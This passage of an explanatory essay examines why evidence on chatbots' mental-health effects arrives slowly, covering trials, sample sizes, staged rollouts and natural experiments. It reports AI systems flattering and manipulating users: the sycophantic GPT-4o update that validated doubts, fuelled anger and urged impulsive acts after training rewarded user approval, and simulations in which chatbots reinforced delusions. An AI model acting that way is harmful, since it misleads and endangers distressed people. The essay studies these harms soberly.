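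Expectations may have influenced the answers too, since everybody knew how long they had gone without AI. At the follow-up, people in the fourteen-day group said they were using AI much less than the others (0.43 SD), but there was no significant difference in ChatGPT use among the 326 participants who shared their records. The fourteen-day group may have cut down on other AI tools, or they may have given the answer that seemed fitting after two weeks without AI. But people who expected to feel better without AI should also have reported better moods, and they did not.

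| Trial | Time since ChatGPT's launch | What chance decided | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 2.3 years | Typing or voice; type of topic | No significant effects |
| Kirk and colleagues | 3.0 years | How friendly the chatbot was | More attachment; emotional health unchanged |
| UBC | 3.4 years | Chatbot, fellow student or journal | Chatbot no better than a journal |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3.4 years | How agreeable the chatbot was | Lower satisfaction with social life; mood unchanged |
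| Fréget and colleagues | 3.7 years | Daily personal AI conversations or usual behaviour | More loneliness and depressed mood |
| *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* | 4.0 years | Fourteen days without AI or one | Less loneliness; mood unchanged |

The last two trials both found more loneliness with more AI use, even though the French trial added chatbot conversations and the American one took AI away. Their likely biases also differ. Participants who hope a chatbot will be good company would tend to hide the harm in the French trial, while participants who hope for relief from AI would tend to exaggerate it in the American one. The UBC trial also compared chatbot use with none and found no difference from the journal group, but it was too small to detect an effect of 0.10 SD. Ibrahim and colleagues also had a group with no assigned chatbot, but the lower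 satisfaction they report is relative to the neutral chatbot. Taken together, these results make a small harmful effect on loneliness more likely than not. The evidence on mood is weaker, because only the French trial found a change. Stopping AI use is also different from never having started, so neither trial measures what four years of ChatGPT have done.

On this reading, the detection lag for loneliness was about three years and eight months. It would be shorter if either the 2025 Replika trial or the UBC trial counts as detection. Both were smaller but also had control groups.

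### Delusions and suicide

Severe harms are too rare to detect in these six trials, which had only about 17,700 participants in total and lasted about a month at most. Trials are also safer than ordinary life because researchers such as Kirk and colleagues monitor participants' welfare throughout.

Researchers therefore know about delusions mainly from individual cases. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, August 2026) reviewed these cases. Three beliefs recur: that the person is having a spiritual awakening or uncovering hidden truths, that the chatbot is conscious or godlike, and that it loves them. Most cases began with everyday use, and the beliefs gradually grew stranger as the chatbot affirmed them. Hallucinations, which are common in schizophrenia, are rare in these reports.

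The proposed mechanism is a loop in which a user types something slightly odd, the chatbot agrees and elaborates, and the user returns with something odder. Simulations make this plausible. In one set of tests that Au Yeung and colleagues describe, every model reinforced a simulated user's delusions to some degree, and the models offered help or a warning in only about 40% of the turns that called for it. Larger models did no better. Researchers would still have to find out how often such replies change what a real person believes, because the tests measured only what chatbots write.

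Researchers have not established that chatbots cause psychosis. People with psychosis have long had delusions about the technology of their day, and someone entering a manic episode may stay up all night typing, in which case heavy chatbot use is an early symptom and not a cause. Au Yeung and colleagues therefore write “AI-associated psychosis” instead of the popular term “AI psychosis”. They do think chatbots may be new in helping to build the delusion. Unlike a television, a chatbot replies to a person who thinks it is sending them messages.

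Health records ought to help, because they cover both people who became ill and people who did not. So far they have mostly supplied more cases, such as those in the American provider's count described earlier and in early work suggesting that chatbots may have worsened eating disorders and other existing conditions. To estimate an effect, researchers would also need to know which patients did not use chatbots, which records cannot show unless clinicians routinely ask.

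Families have sued chatbot companies after the deaths of young users, and in December 2025 the US National Association of Attorneys General warned leading AI companies that “sycophantic and delusional” AI was a danger to the public. A verdict in one case, like the inquest into Molly Russell's death, would not show whether suicide has become more common among users. Lawsuits may add more to population-level evidence by bringing out internal documents, as happened with Meta's Project Mercury.

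Reports of severe harm can also seem stronger in headlines than in the underlying research. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Harrison Dupré, October 2026) covers a review by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London. The review links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms and suicidal acts, and mentions possible benefits such as short-term relief from loneliness. According to the article's headline, chatbots appear to be causing serious psychological harm. But the review relies on existing case reports and surveys, so it has the same weaknesses they do.

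### Why a share of users in crisis is not a rate of harm

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Au Yeung and colleagues calculate that with 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

These are estimates of how many people in crisis use ChatGPT. The number harmed is that figure minus the number of the same people who would have been in crisis without it, which nobody has measured. Even if OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% is exactly right, it is equally consistent with ChatGPT causing cases, preventing them, or having no net effect. If 0.10% of these users would have been planning suicide that week without ChatGPT, it caused 400,000 additional cases. If 0.15% would have been, it caused none, and if 0.20%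 would have been, it prevented 400,000.

Comparing the share among ChatGPT's users with the rate of suicidal planning in the general population would not show whether ChatGPT harms them. Users differ from other people in age and in many other ways, and someone in crisis may open ChatGPT at night because nobody else is awake. That would raise the share among users even if every one of those conversations helped.

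A weekly share also can't be turned into a yearly number of people. A weekly figure of 1.2 million people in crisis could mean anywhere from 1.2 million people a year, if they were the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week. A rate of harm would also have to count only new cases, not people who were already ill when they started using the product.

The estimates could also miss real harm. A man who becomes convinced that he has made a great discovery may seem merely enthusiastic in his chats, while his family can see that he has stopped sleeping. Someone else may become more withdrawn over months without typing anything alarming. A fall in the share after a safety update would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that fewer users are in crisis or that fewer are telling ChatGPT about it.

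## Why the lags were long: a comparison

The table compares the main dates for social media, smartphones and chatbots, with the time since launch in brackets. A population-scale estimate here covers whole communities or a national sample rather than recruited volunteers.

| | Social media | Smartphones | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Facebook, February 2004 | iPhone, June 2007 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
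| Use by about half of American adults | May 2011 (7.3 years) | January 2013 (5.5 years) | February 2026 (3.2 years) |
| First randomised estimate | Tromholt, 2016 (12 years) | German trial, 2022 (15 years) | Fang and colleagues, March 2025 (2.3 years) |
| First population-scale estimate | Facebook at colleges, August 2021 (17.5 years) | 3G coverage only, 2022–23 (15–16 years) | Perlis and colleagues, May 2026 (3.4 years) |
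| Known private findings | Project Mercury, 2020 (public in November 2025) | None known | None known |

The gap is even wider when counted from mass use. The first randomised estimate came about five years after half of American adults were on social media and about nine years after half owned a smartphone. For chatbots, it came eleven months before half of American adults were using them.

### What makes the comparison unfair

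ChatGPT is four years old, so no lag in its column can be longer than that. If chatbots cause a harm that takes a decade to develop, it can't be in the table yet.

The entries also measure different outcomes, and each outcome has its own lag. Tromholt measured well-being, the German smartphone trial measured depression and anxiety, and most of the chatbot trials measured loneliness. Contractor and Reyes, for example, ran a randomised experiment on AI and learning with 210 undergraduates, which can't be used to work out when researchers measured loneliness.

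Even for loneliness, the chatbot date depends on which study is counted. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reported experiments eight months before Fang and colleagues reported their trial, which compared kinds of chatbot only with each other. The population-scale entries are also hard to compare. Perlis and colleagues analyzed 19,099 adults, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*, but those adults chose how much AI to use, whereas students did not choose when Facebook reached their college. The smartphone entry is about mobile networks rather than smartphones themselves. Using instead the 2024 study of school phone bans that Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite would make that lag about 17 years.

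Researchers were also better prepared this time. Fréget and colleagues registered the French trial on 3 January 2026, planned to finish collecting data by the end of February, and had a working paper out by early August. For the 2020 Facebook and Instagram trials, more than four years passed between the final survey and the published results on mood. The French economists could also build on earlier work, including the 2018 Facebook trial and the college study, both of which they cite.

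All three technologies are in the table because people already suspected they were harmful, and researchers mostly looked for the harms people suspected. The lags therefore show how long it took to check a suspicion. A harm nobody has thought of could take much longer to detect.

The row on private findings is the least informative. The Project Mercury cell would also read "none known" if school districts hadn't sued Meta. OpenAI did publish a study of emotional use of ChatGPT alongside Fang and colleagues' trial, which it announced in a post on its forum, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*. That is to its credit, but it isn't evidence about any studies a company hasn't published.

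### Small effects need thousands of people

Most of the average effects that researchers eventually found were small, and a trial needs many people to tell a small effect from chance. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the true effect in standard deviations. The difference between two group averages has a standard error of √(2/n), which is roughly how far chance typically moves it. Researchers normally count a difference as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 adds enough margin for a true effect of size d to pass that threshold in 80% of trials.

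For an effect of 0.06 SD, about what the 2020 trial found for Facebook, the formula gives 15.68 ÷ 0.06², or about 4,400 people per group. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample. An effect of 0.4 SD requires about 100 people per group, 0.2 SD about 400, and 0.1 SD about 1,600.

The French trial's plan is consistent with this. Fréget and colleagues meant to recruit 10,000 people and expected to lose a fifth of them, leaving about 4,000 per group. Solving the formula for d gives 2.8 × √(2/4,000) = 0.063, which rounds to the 0.06 SD in their plan. They note that this is conservative because it ignores the precision gained by adjusting for starting scores. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.7, the adjustment removes about half the chance variation, and the same trial could detect about 0.045 SD.

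Tromholt's 2015 trial had 1,095 participants, or about 550 per group if split evenly, which is enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.17 SD. If leaving Facebook improved well-being by 0.06 SD, a trial of that size would miss the effect about five times in six. It would find a significant benefit only when chance raised the estimate to at least 0.12 SD, twice the true effect. Small trials of a small effect will therefore produce many null results and a few exaggerated ones, which is probably one reason the early experiments seemed to contradict each other.

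Facebook had enough users for a much larger trial long before 2020, so the main obstacles were cost and access. In the 2020 trials, participant payments alone would have cost about $2 million if everyone had earned the full amount, and Meta placed the invitations.

A large dataset can also be less precise than you would expect from its size. The college study had more than 430,000 survey responses, but its standard error was 0.033 SD, the same as a simple randomised trial with about 1,800 people per group. Facebook reached all the students at a college together, so more responses from the same college added little information about Facebook's effect.

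People may not notice a small harm to themselves. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that participants in the French trial rated their AI conversations as pleasant even as they became lonelier. A company that relied on satisfaction ratings would have missed the harm.

### Rare outcomes need millions

When none of the n people in a trial suffers a particular harm, drug safety researchers can use the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% limit on the risk at about 3/n. The limit is the risk p that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no cases, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes using the rule to set an upper limit on the risk of side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials.

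Applying the rule to psychosis requires a normal rate for comparison. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of adults and found 26.6 new cases per 100,000 person-years (one person followed for one year), or about 2.2 per 100,000 people each month.

If 6,000 people used a chatbot in a month-long trial and none developed psychosis, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate at 3/6,000, or 50 cases per 100,000 people in the month. The trial could not rule out a twentyfold increase. Researchers also have to look for the outcome, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers searched for harm before trusting a report of zero cases. Fréget and colleagues' planned surveys covered mood and loneliness but not psychosis.

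Detecting a modest rise takes far more people. To compare two rates, r₁ and r₂, the sample-size formula becomes:

person-years per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₂ − r₁)²

Detecting a 20% rise from a round baseline of 25 cases per 100,000 person-years, to 30, would take about 1.7 million person-years per group. Using Jongsma and colleagues' rate of 26.6 lowers the requirement slightly, to 1.6 million, with about 430 expected cases in one group and 520 in the other. Across their confidence interval for the baseline, 22.0 to 31.7, the requirement falls from 2.0 million to 1.4 million. Detecting a doubling of the rate would take only about 88,000 person-years per group.

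ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users accumulate 1.6 million person-years of exposure in about half a day, so even numbers this large are reachable. But researchers lack a record of who became ill and a comparison group.

Differences in how health services count cases can easily hide a 20% effect. Jongsma and colleagues found that studies using population registers reported about 2.5 times as much schizophrenia as studies counting people's first contact with services. They also found that men had a 44% higher rate of psychosis than women. If 60% of chatbot users and 40% of non-users were men, the rate of psychosis would be about 7% higher among users even if chatbots had no effect.

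Voluntary reports do not solve this problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that, under official guidance, companies should not estimate how common a side effect is from the number of reports people send in. The same caution applies to counts of chatbot users who say they were harmed.

### The comparison group disappears

A bigger sample reduces only chance error. If users and non-users would have scored 0.1 SD apart anyway, a survey of ten million people will still be wrong by 0.1 SD, despite its very narrow margin of error.

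This problem grows as a technology spreads. When half of children have a phone, many of the others have parents who will buy them one a little later. Once nearly all children have one, the rest are likely to come from unusual families. Social media is now so common that Bak-Coleman and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to find non-users who represent the general population.

The comparison at American colleges lasted less than two years, and economists could use it later only because a health survey was already running. If the survey had started in 2006, later research could not have recovered the comparison.

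Some of that opportunity remains for chatbots, since about half of American adults do not use one. But many of these non-users probably read AI summaries in search results, and non-users differ from users in age and many other ways.

The usual substitute, a deactivation experiment, measures the effect of a short break from social media rather than the effect of joining. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, gives the example of 16-year-olds who joined at 14. Measuring how social media affected them would require comparing two years of use with none. A typical trial instead compares two years and three weeks of use with two years of use followed by three weeks off. Recruiting more users doesn't solve this, because a trial of joining needs people who have never joined.

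In a 2026 field experiment on X, formerly Twitter, moving people from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one had political effects, but moving people the other way had no detectable effect. This supports Bak-Coleman and colleagues' warning that stopping use may not undo its effects. The evidence is about politics, not mental health, but it suggests that the usual assumption that starting and stopping have opposite effects is risky. Studies of stopping can also mislead because withdrawal is unpleasant. Smokers who quit are irritable for a while, so a two-week trial of quitting could make cigarettes look good for people's mood.

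### The product changes during the study

Haidt wrote in *The Atlantic* that a study typically takes a couple of years to conduct and publish, and that reviews of such studies take five or more, while a platform can change dramatically in a few years. The product may therefore have changed by the time researchers agree about its effects.

Felton explains that a trial of a product with several versions measures an average of their effects, weighted toward the versions that participants used most. Suppose a chatbot raises loneliness by 0.02 SD for the first eight months of a year-long trial, and an update then raises the effect to 0.14 SD for the last four. If the effects average over time, the trial's estimate will be (8 × 0.02 + 4 × 0.14) ÷ 12 = 0.06 SD. Neither version had that effect, and the estimate understates the harm of the version still in use by more than half. With ten times as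 many participants, the researchers would get the same 0.06 with a smaller margin of error.

Old estimates are still useful if the harmful feature is still in use. For instance, if unfavourable comparison with friends explains the college result, that result remains relevant to any product that encourages such comparison. Bak-Coleman and colleagues would prefer researchers to test particular features, such as ranking posts by engagement, and repeat the tests as the platform changes. These tests give companies and regulators something specific to change, but they cannot measure the effect of the whole product over ten years.

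### Effects that work through whole social groups

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue against treating null results from individual-level trials as reassuring, because a trial can be large, well run and correct about individuals and still miss what a technology does to a society. Their clearest example is an experiment in which Facebook showed American users a message that let them share that they had voted and see how many others had. The message directly produced about 60,000 extra votes. Another 280,000 came from the friends of people who saw it, so a researcher who counted only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the total.

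Felton applies similar reasoning to teenagers' mental health. A girl who doesn't use social media still has friends who do. They show her posts, make plans online without her, and may be more anxious because of their own use. News outlets may also have changed what they publish to suit social media, which affects her if she reads the news. Felton compares her to the one person who quits smoking in a badly ventilated building full of smokers.

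The difference is easy to see in invented numbers. Let Y be a girl's distress score, with a standard deviation of 20 points:

- Quitting alone: Y(she quits, others use) − Y(everyone uses) = 49 − 50 = −1 point, or 0.05 SD.
- Everyone quitting: Y(everyone quits) − Y(everyone uses) = 44 − 50 = −6 points, or 0.30 SD.

A trial that randomises scattered individuals estimates the first effect, and even with a million participants it would still correctly estimate it at 0.05 SD. But the claim that social media has harmed a generation is about the second effect, which such a trial doesn't measure.

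Chatbots could have spillovers too. In the French trial, people assigned to AI conversations spent less time with friends and relatives. Those friends and relatives lost that time too, and they were probably not in the trial.

An obvious objection is that this argument makes the claim of harm harder to refute, because trials on individuals count as support if they find harm, but if they find none, the harm is said to lie in the group. Haidt and Rausch's chapter in the World Happiness Report (2026) lists experiments in reducing social media use among its evidence of harm, so a sceptic can fairly ask why such experiments should count only when they find harm.

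Treating these estimates as lower bounds is defensible only if they reliably understate the effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect that they usually do but concede that overestimation is possible, and participants who expect to feel better without social media push the estimates up. The researchers' argument shows that a collective effect could exist despite a null result, but it provides no evidence that one does.

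Felton offers a way to check for group effects. If they matter, studies of whole groups should find larger effects than comparable studies of individuals. The evidence on Facebook so far gives this little support. The college study covered whole student communities, yet it found about the same effect as the 2018 trial, in which people left Facebook individually (just under 0.1 SD in both). If spillovers multiplied the harm fivefold, as they did the effect in the voting experiment, the college study should have found something like 0.4 SD, far above the top of its confidence interval. The two studies differ too much for this comparison to be conclusive, but it is evidence against very large spillovers among students in 2004 and 2005. School phone bans, which also cover whole groups, have produced mixed results.

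An Indonesian experiment tested the idea more directly. *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental* (2026) describes a trial that SMRC, a polling firm, ran with Princeton University among 1,502 adults in 30 provincial capitals. For a month, 399 people were to give up social media alone, 701 were to do so with willing members of their household, and 402 carried on as usual. Felton, citing the researchers' working paper, calls the result suggestive evidence that larger-scale interventions have larger effects per person.

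"Suggestive" seems right. With groups of that size, the smallest gap the trial could reliably detect between quitting alone and quitting together was about 0.18 SD, before any adjustment for starting scores. Only about a third of the other household members complied, which would hide some of any group effect. But those who joined in were also paid, so their households received more money. Quitting together may also have helped participants stick to the break, which would increase the benefit without any spillover.

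Randomising whole schools would be a better test for teenagers, but pupils at the same school resemble one another, so each adds less information than a pupil sampled independently. If 2% of the variation in scores lies between schools of 500 pupils, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 499 × 0.02, or about 11. Detecting an effect of 0.06 SD would then take about 48,000 pupils per group, or nearly 100 schools per group. Detecting 0.30 SD would take only about 1,900 pupils, or four schools per group, and in practice a few more, because such a small number of schools could easily differ by chance. If the group effect is large, then, sample size doesn't explain the lack of evidence, though persuading whole schools to stay off social media would be hard.

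The claim becomes much harder to test when the supposed harm works through a whole country's culture or news media. A trial that compares schools will miss the effect because every school in the country is exposed. Researchers could compare countries with different rules, but there are few such countries and they differ in many other ways. People who believe in such an effect can keep the claim testable by saying beforehand how large it should be and whether it should appear among friends, across schools or only between countries.

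## Staged rollouts

A company decides who gets a new model and when, so it could create the kind of comparison group that researchers studying Facebook found only by luck. Whether it creates one depends on how it stages the release. The term "staged release" covers four practices with different aims.

| Practice | Who gets the model first | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual rollout | A small share of users, then everyone, often within days | Catching crashes and obvious faults |
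| Restricted access | Vetted people and organisations | Keeping dangerous capabilities away from criminals |
| Release by country or age group | People whom the law or company policy allows | Obeying rules, protecting children |
| Random-order rollout | Groups drawn by lot | Measuring the model's effect on people |

Only a random-order rollout is designed to estimate effects on people. A gradual rollout usually ends before anyone's mental health could change. Restricted access can last for months, but the people with access are unusual, and the restriction may not apply to ordinary conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable, while vetted users can get Mythos, which has looser safeguards in areas such as biology. Both versions use the same underlying model for ordinary conversations, such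 as one about a divorce.

Releasing a product by country or age group can happen to produce a credible estimate of its effects, as Facebook's college-by-college opening did. But choosing the order of colleges at random would have removed the main doubt about that estimate.

### How a stepped-wedge trial works

Medical researchers call a random-order rollout a stepped-wedge trial, after the staircase shape it makes on a chart. *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial* (2015), a guide in the medical journal *BMJ*, describes the procedure. Researchers divide the population into groups, measure the outcome in all of them before any receives the intervention, and choose the order at random. At regular intervals another group receives the intervention, and researchers keep measuring all the groups until every one has it.

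Suppose a company plans to release a new chatbot model in four regions at three-month intervals. It surveys all four regions from January to March, then draws lots for the release order. North gets the model in April, East in July, South in October and West the following January. These invented figures are average distress scores on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Bold marks the periods when a region has the model.

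| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Jan–Mar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | **43** | **45** | **44** | **46** |
| East | 36 | 37 | **41** | **40** | **42** |
| South | 42 | 43 | 45 | **46** | **48** |
| West | 38 | 39 | 41 | 40 | **44** |

The bold scores average 43.9 and the others 40.1. This difference of 3.8 points is nearly twice the model's true effect in this example, 2 points, because the bold scores mostly come from later in the year, when distress was higher everywhere.

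Comparing the change in a region that gets the model with the change in regions still waiting removes the trend. When North got the model, its distress rose by 3 points, while distress in each waiting region rose by 1, which gives an effect of 3 − 1 = 2 points. The same calculation gives 4 − 2 = 2 for East and 1 − (−1) = 2 for South, since distress in West fell by a point in the quarter South got the model. West gives no such estimate because no region is still waiting when it gets the model. The estimated effect is therefore 2 points, or 0.1 SD. Each step is a difference-in-differences calculation, with the order of the regions chosen at random.

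Time trends can mislead real evaluations too. The *BMJ* guide describes Matching Michigan, a programme to prevent bloodstream infections in British intensive care units. Four groups of units joined at different dates between 2009 and 2011. The programme looked successful at first, but after the researchers allowed for the general trend, they found no evidence that it had worked, although units still waiting to join may have adopted parts of it early.

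The design can also measure effects on mental health. In a Dutch trial, 17 nursing homes each introduced a programme for managing depression on one of five randomly assigned dates, about four months apart. The programme reduced the prevalence of depression by about 7% (95% confidence interval 1% to 14%).

### What the design needs

A stepped-wedge trial needs a random rollout order and measurements from before the first wave. Britain's Sure Start programme, which supported young children in poor areas, had neither. The government would not let researchers randomly choose which areas went without, but it still introduced the local programmes in six waves between 1999 and 2003. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) argues that randomising the rollout order would have been fair and informative. Because nobody had taken measurements beforehand, the £20 million evaluation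 could not separate the programme's effects from changes already under way.

Four regions are enough to explain the method but too few to give reliable results. There are only 24 possible orders, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance at least one time in 24, or 4.2%. *Minimum number of clusters and comparison of analysis methods* tested the usual statistical techniques on simulated trials with few groups and found none that both gave unbiased estimates and kept the false-alarm rate at 5%. Using whole countries as the groups makes the results even less reliable, because the analysis usually assumes that every group would have followed the same trend. Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, warn that trials with a few groups in each of several countries are unlikely to meet that assumption. Hundreds of towns would be better, although people in neighbouring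 towns talk to each other, so effects would spread between groups and make the comparison less clear.

The intervals also need to be longer than the effect takes to appear, which is the hardest requirement to meet for chatbots. In the example, the last comparison with a region that lacks the model ends in December, nine months after North received it. Among the reports of chatbot harm that gave a duration of use, the median was 12 months. A harm that took that long would appear in North only after West had the model too. Intervals of a year would solve this, but West would then get the model three years after North. OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in its first year, so the model being tested would be obsolete long before the trial ended.

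A delayed effect can even reverse the result. Suppose the model has no effect on distress during its first three months in a region and then raises it by 4 points. Distress in North would rise in July, just as East got the model. Using North as a comparison for East would then make it look as if the model had lowered East's distress by 4 points. *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary* (Lee, Turner and Kenny, 2025) points out that the traditional analysis assumes an immediate and constant effect and can be severely misleading when the effect changes with time.

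Newer methods drop that assumption, but they need more data. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2026), in *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials*, calculated that the sample often has to be 1.5 to 3 times as large, and sometimes much larger. They also found that the design is far better at detecting short-term effects than long-term ones. For long-term effects, they suggest considering a design in which some groups go without the intervention for the whole trial, as holdout groups do.

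The trial that gave the design its name seems to contradict this. In the 1980s, health authorities in the Gambia added a hepatitis B vaccine to infant vaccinations in a new, randomly chosen area every 10 to 12 weeks, covering the country in about four years. Researchers wanted to know whether the vaccine prevented liver disease, which could take 30 years to establish. The short intervals could work because only infants got the vaccine, so children born before it reached their area remained a comparison group for decades. Adults waiting for a chatbot would all get it within the year, and the difference in exposure between regions would soon be trivial.

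A random-order rollout also compares the new model with whatever people use while they wait, usually the previous model or a competitor's. It can therefore show whether an update made a chatbot worse for people, but not whether people would be better off without chatbots.

### From GPT-2 to the 2026 system cards

The best-known staged release in AI is that of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. OpenAI released a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February, versions with 355 million and 774 million in May and August, and the full model with 1.5 billion in November.

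The stages were model sizes, and each version became available to everyone at once, so there was never a group without access. OpenAI used the nine months to watch online forums for misuse, and found some discussion of it but little sign that anyone had acted. Its four research partners studied disinformation, extremist misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text. This approach was reasonable for a model that few people would confide in, but it could not have revealed an effect on users' mental health.

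Staging also requires control over who has the model. Outsiders built their own versions of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the largest one. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the later example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered only through a hosted service. Somebody leaked the model itself 12 days later. The paper also says that staged releases have no standard length, while substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

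*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board, rather than the developer, should decide who gets early access to a model. Auditors chosen by the developer might fear losing access if they published unflattering results. The proposal was about audits, but such a board could also randomize the order of a staged rollout.

By 2026, leading companies were testing their models on mental health before release, but they measured only the models' replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on conversations about self-harm in which no single message reveals the danger. Separate tests for users under 18 cover eating disorders and emotional reliance, among other subjects. OpenAI warns that the under-18 results don't estimate how often bad replies occur in normal use, because it deliberately chose difficult cases. The results also can't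 show what happened to teenagers after they used the model.

Anthropic's card includes mental health evaluations covering suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. In its June 2026 card for two earlier models, Anthropic reported that some replies about suicide and self-harm were worse than those of its previous models. It said that changing its chatbot's standing instructions had largely dealt with this and other problems. This information is useful before a release, and Anthropic got it without having to wait.

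Better replies do not necessarily mean healthier users. In October 2025, OpenAI compared two versions of ChatGPT's default model on difficult conversations. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 93% on a mental health test and from 51% to 98% on emotional reliance. OpenAI says another AI model graded the replies against the company's own rules. If those rules are wrong about what helps a distressed person, the scores could rise without users doing any better.

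The companies' safety frameworks, which set conditions for releasing dangerous models, focus on catastrophes. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy addresses the most serious risks, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A 0.1 SD rise in loneliness would fall far below such thresholds. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, does call for field tests of AI's effects on society, with labour, misinformation and privacy as its examples.

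### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o on a small number of users first, and the results favored release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's own account. The new version did well on standard evaluations. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares them with users of the old one. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. Users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response.

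The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. ChatGPT became markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

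A change in training was probably part of the cause. OpenAI had begun rewarding the model for replies that users rated with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes rate agreeable replies more highly. The A/B test also measured user approval, so it was likely to pass an overly agreeable model.

A slower staged rollout would not have helped if the outcome measured was user approval. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of participants chose to continue with a sycophantic chatbot after trying three styles. If that is the true share, a test on 1,000 people would typically find a share between 51.5% and 57.7%, and a test on 100,000 would find one between 54.3% and 54.9%. The larger test would only make the company more confident in releasing the sycophantic version.

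ChatGPT also had enough users to test for a change in mood. One in 10,000 of its weekly users would have been 50,000 people, over five times as many as a trial needs to detect a change of 0.06 SD. The test needed to include a question about mood and run for enough weeks for the answers to change. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had “focused too much on short-term feedback” and not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

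OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to stop a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned, in some cases, an early "alpha" phase for users who volunteer. These changes should catch a similar fault sooner. But volunteers are a poor comparison group, and none of OpenAI's listed changes involves asking users how they are weeks later.

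The episode is also weak evidence about harm. OpenAI noticed a change in the model's responses, not in anyone's health. The faulty version was available to everyone for only a few days, and there seems to be no published estimate of its effects on users.

### Blocks and withdrawals as natural experiments

When a government blocks a chatbot or a company withdraws one, some people lose access while others keep it. Researchers could in principle compare the two groups, as they would in a staged rollout. Three such events look promising, but there seems to be no published estimate of how any of them affected well-being.

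After Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block also rose.

Well-being would have been much harder to study. Suppose that 5% of Italians used ChatGPT and that losing it improved each user's mood by 0.1 SD. The national average would have improved by 0.005 SD, and detecting that would require surveying more than 600,000 people in Italy and as many in a comparison country. A survey limited to people who already used ChatGPT would need far fewer people, but it would have had to start before the block.

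Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. Researchers could estimate the effect of this change by comparing 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after it. Turning 18 changes other things in a person's life, but it did so before November 2025 too, so the comparison over time would remove much of the problem. Teenagers who lied about their age or moved to another chatbot would make any effect look smaller.

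GPT-4o's retirement is the least promising of the three. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days after complaints, and retired it there in February 2026. Everyone still using it lost access at the same time, and the obvious comparison group, people who had already moved to newer models, was probably less attached to it.

Users' reactions to a withdrawal are also hard to interpret. After Replika removed erotic role play from its companion chatbots in 2023, De Freitas and colleagues found that many users mourned the companion they felt they had lost. This is about as close as research on such an event has come to measuring well-being. But we would expect users to grieve whether the companion had been good for them or had made them dependent, so we can't tell from their grief whether they would have been happier if they had never started.

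A company could learn more by withdrawing a model in stages. The *BMJ* guide describes a version of the stepped wedge that removes an existing service from one group after another, and researchers in Australia have used it to study the removal of weekend health services from twelve hospital wards. OpenAI could have retired GPT-4o this way, choosing at random who lost it first and surveying all users throughout. This would still measure the effect of losing the model, but with a proper comparison group.

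### The case for fast release

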